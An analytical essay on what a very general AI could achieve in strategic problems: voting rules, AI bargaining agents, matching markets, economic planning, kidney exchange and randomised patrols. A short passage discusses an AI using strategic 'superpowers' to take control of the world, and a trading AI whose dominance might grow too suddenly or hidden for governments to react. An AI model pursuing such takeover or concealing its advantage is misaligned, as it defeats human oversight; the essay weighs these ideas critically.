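Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite separately proved a related theorem about honesty in the 1970s. If a rule picks one winner from people's rankings, never leaves the result to chance and allows at least three possible winners, then either one person always decides or somebody can sometimes gain by lying. Suppose four people favour X, three favour Y, and two favour Z but prefer Y to X. If the plan with the most first choices wins, X wins when everyone is honest, but the two supporters of Z can make Y win by falsely ranking it first.

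A more intelligent mediator cannot escape either theorem, but it can look for cases in which the conditions do not apply:

- **Preferences along a line.** If three parties want a budget of 2, 5 and 9 million and each prefers amounts closer to its own choice, the AI can pick the middle one, 5. The party that wants 9 gains nothing by asking for 20. A majority also prefers 5 to any other amount.
- **Strength of preference.** Arrow's theorem assumes that the rule uses only rankings. An AI that knew how much each person stood to gain could choose the largest total, but it would need a way to compare one person's gains with another's, and people would have a reason to exaggerate.
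- **Payments.** If people can pay each other, a rule such as the VCG mechanism can make honesty the best policy, although it may need outside money.
- **Chance.** The AI could draw one person at random and adopt their first choice. Nobody would gain by lying, but the group might end up with a plan that almost everyone else hates.

People may also lie less if a profitable lie is hard to find. In 1991, John Bartholdi and James Orlin proved that under the single transferable vote, a system in which voters rank the candidates, working out whether one voter can gain by misreporting is NP-hard. NP-hardness describes only the worst case, so voters with capable AI advisers might still find profitable lies in many ordinary elections.

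## Benefits claimed for a very general AI

The last step of the argument is that large benefits would follow if an AI could solve hard strategic problems. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) makes one of the broadest such claims. He finds it hard to think of a problem that a superintelligence could not at least help us solve, and his examples include disease, poverty and environmental destruction. He also expects a superintelligence to be better than people at working out which policies would lead to which results.

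Of these problems, curing a disease is mostly a scientific one, with no opponent trying to mislead anyone. Ending poverty or pollution also requires changing the behaviour of people who gain from the present arrangements.

According to *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's summary of one chapter of Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, strategising is one of six "superpowers" that might be particularly important to an AI that wanted to take control of the world. It means achieving distant goals and overcoming opposition. An ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation, so an AI with this one would beat its opponents almost by definition. It is unclear whether greater intelligence would produce such a lead. The summary quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who doubts that a large gain in intelligence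 must bring an equally large gain in power. He points out that brains grew much more before humans appeared than afterwards, but the earlier growth had no comparable effect.

### Returns to intelligence

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei suggests asking how much being smarter helps with a particular task, and how soon. He compares intelligence to the pilots in an air force, since hiring more of them doesn't help much once the planes run out. His list of limiting factors has five entries:

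- **The speed of the outside world.** Experiments take time, and so does communicating with people.
- **Missing data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- **Intrinsic complexity.** Even a very powerful AI could predict a chaotic system only slightly further ahead than today's computers.
- **Constraints from humans.** Laws, habits and governments are hard to change.
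- **Physical laws.** Computation, for example, needs a minimum amount of energy.

Amodei expects AI to find ways around many of these limits over time. He thinks major discoveries in biology, such as gene editing, could come at least ten times as often if there were many more talented researchers.

Private information is a form of missing data, but the person who has it may hide it to get a better price, which is not a problem with data from a physics experiment. The list also has no separate entry for opponents who become more intelligent at the same time. The framework therefore fits medicine better than it fits bargaining or war. The table below applies the same question to strategic problems, with medicine for comparison.

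| Claimed benefit | Kind of problem | Is computation a limit? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster cures | One decision-maker against nature | Sometimes | Data and time for experiments |
| Deals over noise, traffic and building | Bargaining among many people | Rarely | Private information, enforcement |
| Better job matching | Matching two groups | No | Learning people's preferences |
| A planned economy | Optimisation based on other people's reports | Only for the exact optimum | Private information, commitment |
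| More kidney exchanges | Matching | NP-hard, but usually manageable | Hospitals' incentives, commitment |
| Less predictable security patrols | Zero-sum or close to it | Manageable | Predicting attackers |
| Peace settlements | Bargaining between states | Rarely | Private information, commitment |
| Advantage over rivals | Zero-sum or close to it | Little | Rivals' own AIs and resources |

### AI agents that bargain for people

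The economist Ronald Coase argued that people could settle many disputes privately if bargaining cost nothing. Suppose a lorry owner can save $2 by taking a short cut past 40 homes, and each household would accept 3 cents for the fumes. The owner could pay them $1.20 in total and still save 80 cents. Nobody makes this deal today because finding the households, agreeing on a price and sending 40 payments would cost far more than 80 cents.

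Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* proposes giving everyone a personal AI agent that makes such deals in the background. If a child on the street has asthma, the family's agent asks lorries for a higher price. If a neighbour in labour needs to get to hospital, the agents lower the price to clear the way for her. In a research programme thesis for the British funding agency ARIA, Obadia (2026) describes a similar future in which agents negotiate for people and verify what others do.

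This proposal is a promising use of AI. Krier compares the result to a correlated equilibrium, so computing it should not be the main difficulty. Deals that need everyone's consent are a bigger problem for the proposal.

Suppose a developer needs the agreement of ten homeowners. Krier suggests that each privately enter the least they would accept, and that software use these numbers to make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer with a common price. He expects owners to do best by answering honestly, but that depends on how the software sets the price. If nine owners would accept $20,000, one needs $75,000, and the common price is the highest number entered, the tenth owner can raise everyone's payment by asking for $90,000. The developer could instead offer a fixed $70,000 each. Nobody would gain by lying, but the tenth owner would refuse and the project would fail, even though the owners needed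 only $255,000 in total and the developer was willing to pay $700,000.

Krier's other remedy is a tax on the price people claim. At a 1% rate, an owner who demanded $10 million would owe $100,000 a year. The tax discourages exaggeration, but it also charges people who really value their homes that highly.

Krier accepts several limits. Somebody has to decide whether residents start with a right to quiet or drivers with a right to make noise, and that choice affects who ends up richer. Courts have to make the lorry's owner pay. No outside court can hold a government to its promises, although Krier hopes that public records and automated audits would make them harder to break. A person who wants to release a deadly pathogen does not want to bargain. His proposal therefore suits small, frequent disputes in a country with working courts much better than conflicts between states.

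### Markets that need better information

Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues study similar agents as market participants in *The Coasean Singularity*. They explicitly exclude superintelligence from their analysis, so the benefits they describe require only agents that are cheap, capable and faithful to their users.

With a very general AI, markets could use matching methods that currently require too much effort from people. In deferred acceptance, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962, each job seeker applies to their favourite employer. Every employer provisionally keeps the best applicants it has room for and rejects the others, who apply to their next choice. When the process stops, no job seeker and employer would both prefer each other to their matches. With 1,000 job seekers and 1,000 vacancies, the process needs at most a million applications, which a computer can handle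 in less than a second. But each person first has to rank up to 1,000 jobs. An AI agent could draft that ranking from a conversation and the person's earlier choices.

How well this works depends on how complicated the preferences are. Shahidi and colleagues note that someone selling a house mainly cares about price and speed, whereas a buyer may care about dozens of things, including schools, commuting time and layout. They add that users may fail to explain what they want and that agents may misunderstand them.

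Cheap agents can also make markets worse. Suppose 1,000 job seekers are applying for 1,000 vacancies, each at a different employer. If each job seeker sends 200 applications instead of 10, the average employer has to read 200 instead of 10 to fill the same job. Each job seeker still has a reason to send more. Sellers may also respond to clever shopping agents by making prices harder to compare. Many economists expected the internet to eliminate price differences, but it largely didn't. Shahidi and colleagues leave the overall effect on welfare as an empirical question.

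### Planning an economy

The idea that a computer could plan a whole economy is much older than today's AI. In 1967, the economist Oskar Lange wrote that a computer could solve the equations of a market economy in less than a second. Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, revived the idea in 2016 when he predicted that better data would allow more economic planning.

Computation is less of an obstacle to planning an economy than it may seem. Suppose an economy has 12 million products. A full table of how much of each product goes into every other has 144 trillion entries, but if each product directly uses only 100 others, only 1.2 billion entries are nonzero. A planner can start with the goods that people should receive, add the inputs needed to make them, then the inputs for those inputs, and so on. Fifty rounds of this take about 60 billion multiplications, or a minute at a billion per second.

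Choosing the best goods to produce is harder. In 2012, the statistician Cosma Shalizi discussed a standard bound on the computation needed for linear programming, which grows roughly as n³·⁵, where n is the number of products. Going from 1,000 products to 12 million multiplies this bound by about 190 trillion. But a planner could settle for a good approximation, and no existing economy is at the exact optimum.

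The planner would still need the local knowledge that Hayek described, and people have reasons to distort what they report. Soviet factory managers often hid spare capacity because beating this year's target would raise next year's. A planner could promise never to raise the target, but once it learned the factory's true capacity, it would have a strong reason to break that promise.

Supporters of planning point out that companies such as Walmart already plan on an enormous scale. This shows large plans are feasible, but Walmart buys its supplies at market prices and learns from customers who can shop elsewhere. A planner for the whole economy would have to replace both sources of information.

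Imas and Krishnan tested a tiny version of the problem with language-model agents. Each agent started with one good and wanted a different one. When agents could only barter, most succeeded in very small groups, but the success rate fell below 50% in groups of 8 to 12. A central planner raised the rate only slightly, and letting agents issue IOUs also helped less than the researchers had hoped. With money and an exchange where agents could post bids and offers, every agent got what it wanted.

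The result is weak evidence against planning by a superintelligent AI. If exactly one agent wants each good, a short program with a list of everyone's wants can solve the problem by sending each good straight to the agent that wants it. The experiment is better evidence that capable agents do not automatically create good institutions, since the agents could explain why money would help but never turned their IOUs into money.

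### Kidney exchange

Real applications of game theory show more clearly where the difficulty lies. Many people who need a kidney have a relative who is willing to donate but incompatible. In a kidney exchange, two such patient-donor pairs swap donors, or several pairs form a longer cycle.

Any donor can withdraw at the last moment, and a contract cannot force someone to give up a kidney. Surgeons therefore usually perform all the operations in a cycle at the same time. Three pairs need six operations, so exchanges tend to limit cycles to about three pairs.

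This limit makes the matching problem hard. Finding the largest possible number of transplants is tractable if exchanges allow only two-way swaps, or if they allow cycles of any length. In 2007, David Abraham, Avrim Blum and Tuomas Sandholm proved that the problem is NP-hard when cycles are limited to three pairs. Their program still found optimal solutions for simulated pools of 10,000 pairs, far larger than a typical real pool.

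Surgeons and economists later partly solved the commitment problem with chains that start with a donor who needs no kidney in return. Each patient in the chain can then receive a kidney before their own relative gives one. If a relative backs out, the next patient misses that transplant but still has a donor to offer in another exchange.

By 2019, kidney exchanges accounted for roughly a thousand transplants a year in the United States. Better matching software would help with only some of the remaining problems. In the early years of the national programme, more than 90% of the matches the software proposed never led to a transplant, for reasons such as a late test result or a patient's illness. Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues estimated in 2019 that fixing failures in the market could increase the number of transplants by 30% to 63%. Most exchanges took place within individual hospitals instead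 of through national platforms, partly because the platforms did not reward hospitals enough for submitting patients and donors, and software cannot match pairs that hospitals do not submit.

### Randomised security patrols

Since 2007, police at Los Angeles International Airport have used software to randomise checkpoints and dog patrols. Similar programs have scheduled US air marshals and Coast Guard boats.

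In an invented example, an airport has one patrol and two terminals. An attack would cause damage of 6 at terminal A or 3 at terminal B, and the patrol prevents any attack at the terminal it is guarding. If it always guards A, an attacker who watches for a while will choose B and cause damage of 3. Choosing by coin toss is no better, because an attack on A then causes 3 on average. Guarding A two-thirds of the time and B the rest reduces the expected damage to 2 at either terminal.

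Larger versions take some ingenuity to solve. There are about 17 trillion ways to assign 10 air marshals to 100 flights. In the simplest case, a program can instead choose 100 probabilities, one for each flight having a marshal on board, and then draw a schedule at random in a way that matches them.

Much of the remaining work is describing the problem. Experts have to estimate how bad an attack on each target would be and how attackers choose targets. The Coast Guard's program assumed that attackers sometimes make mistakes.

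The benefit is difficult to measure when attacks are very rare, so Francesco Delle Fave and colleagues ran an experiment, published in 2014, with ticket inspections on the Los Angeles Metro. Earlier schedules had failed because an officer who stopped to deal with a fare evader missed the next train. The team's version updated the plan after each interruption, and officers caught more fare evaders with it than with the comparison schedules. The gain came from a better model of an officer's working day as well as from game theory.

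### General and specialised systems

Specialised software did the computing for the kidney exchanges, the patrols and the US spectrum auction. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argues that this pattern could continue up to superintelligence. In his model, many AI services together could perform almost any task, including developing new services, without a single general agent in charge.

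Krier expects specialisation because running a very general model for every small task is expensive, and developers can instead make smaller models from it for particular uses. Shahidi and colleagues describe a trade-off in which specialists perform better within their field, but generalists can carry a user's preferences from one market to another.

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Manning and colleagues, 2025) directly compared a statistical agent built for a bargaining game with general language models. The statistical agent made the largest gains, but other players often rejected its offers. The language models made more cautious offers and did about as well as people. The statistical agent had an advantage because its designers knew the rules beforehand, which real negotiators often don't.

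A general system's main advantage is in deciding what problem to solve. A matching program for kidney exchange takes the limit on cycle length as given. Somebody had to know enough about surgery, law and incentives to notice that the limit came from donors' freedom to withdraw, and that chains would make withdrawal less harmful. A general AI with that knowledge could frame the problem, choose a model and then call a specialised solver.

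Current evidence that AI can do this well is limited. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They report that expert reviewers rejected research papers written by leading AI agents. It is often easy to check a solver's answer to a fixed game, but no simple test shows whether someone has chosen the right game to solve.

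Drexler could reply that framing a problem is one more service. The disagreement is then mostly about how to organise a broad range of abilities, since hard social problems seem to need that range whether it comes from one agent or many services. They do not obviously need an agent that pursues its own long-term plans.

### Advantage over rivals

An AI that serves one company or country only needs to play better than its rivals. Chess programs, for example, beat people without playing optimally. If an equilibrium is too hard for anyone to compute, its rivals cannot compute it either, so most hardness results give them little protection.

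Other limits, such as the size of a force, matter more. In Frederick Lanchester's model of battle, from the First World War, a force's strength is proportional to the effectiveness of each unit times the square of the number of units. A side outnumbered three to one therefore needs units nine times as effective to break even. An AI adviser might achieve that by choosing where and when to fight, but better tactics alone may not be enough.

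Opponents can also stop playing. One member of the *Superintelligence 8* reading group imagined a trading AI that acquired a large share of the world's wealth. Another replied that governments would close the electronic markets rather than tolerate that much dominance. Governments would have time to react if the AI's advantage grew slowly and obviously, but they might not if it was sudden or hidden.

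A benefit to the winner may also add nothing for everyone else. Suppose companies A and B are dividing a profit of 10, and an AI adviser costs 1. If only one company has an adviser, it gets 7 of the 10 and the other gets 3. If both or neither have one, each gets 5. After paying for the advice, the payoffs to A and B are:

| | B buys no adviser | B buys an adviser |
|---|---|---|
| A buys no adviser | 5, 5 | 3, 6 |
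| A buys an adviser | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

Each company gains 1 by buying, whatever the other does, so both buy and end up worse off than if neither had. Heavy spending on strategic AI is therefore poor evidence that the technology benefits society. Shahidi and colleagues similarly warn that AI agents may only redistribute gains.

### The pace of human and organisational change

Kapoor and colleagues agree that advanced AI is a transformative technology, but they expect the speed of its effects to be determined by how quickly people and organisations change. *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet in this respect.

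In many cases, faster analysis would save little time. If a city takes 24 months to agree on new traffic rules and spends 2 of those on analysis, an AI that does the analysis instantly saves about 8% of the time. The other 22 months go on consultation, votes and legal challenges.

They cite Amodei's essay as an example of the view that superintelligence will easily overcome such obstacles. That seems a little unfair, since he lists human constraints among his five limiting factors. The real disagreement is about how quickly AI could find ways around these constraints. An AI might shorten the consultation by explaining the plan to each resident and finding a compromise, if people trusted it and the law allowed this.

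Kapoor and colleagues do not treat these obstacles as fixed either. They respond to the objection that clinical trials, not drug discovery, will limit the benefits of AI in medicine by asking how trials could become faster. Similarly, Agarwal and colleagues concluded that kidney exchange could recover the lost transplants if hospitals were required to use a shared platform, or if the platforms' rules and the way hospitals are reimbursed were changed. An AI could help design those changes, but governments, insurers and hospitals would still have to adopt them.
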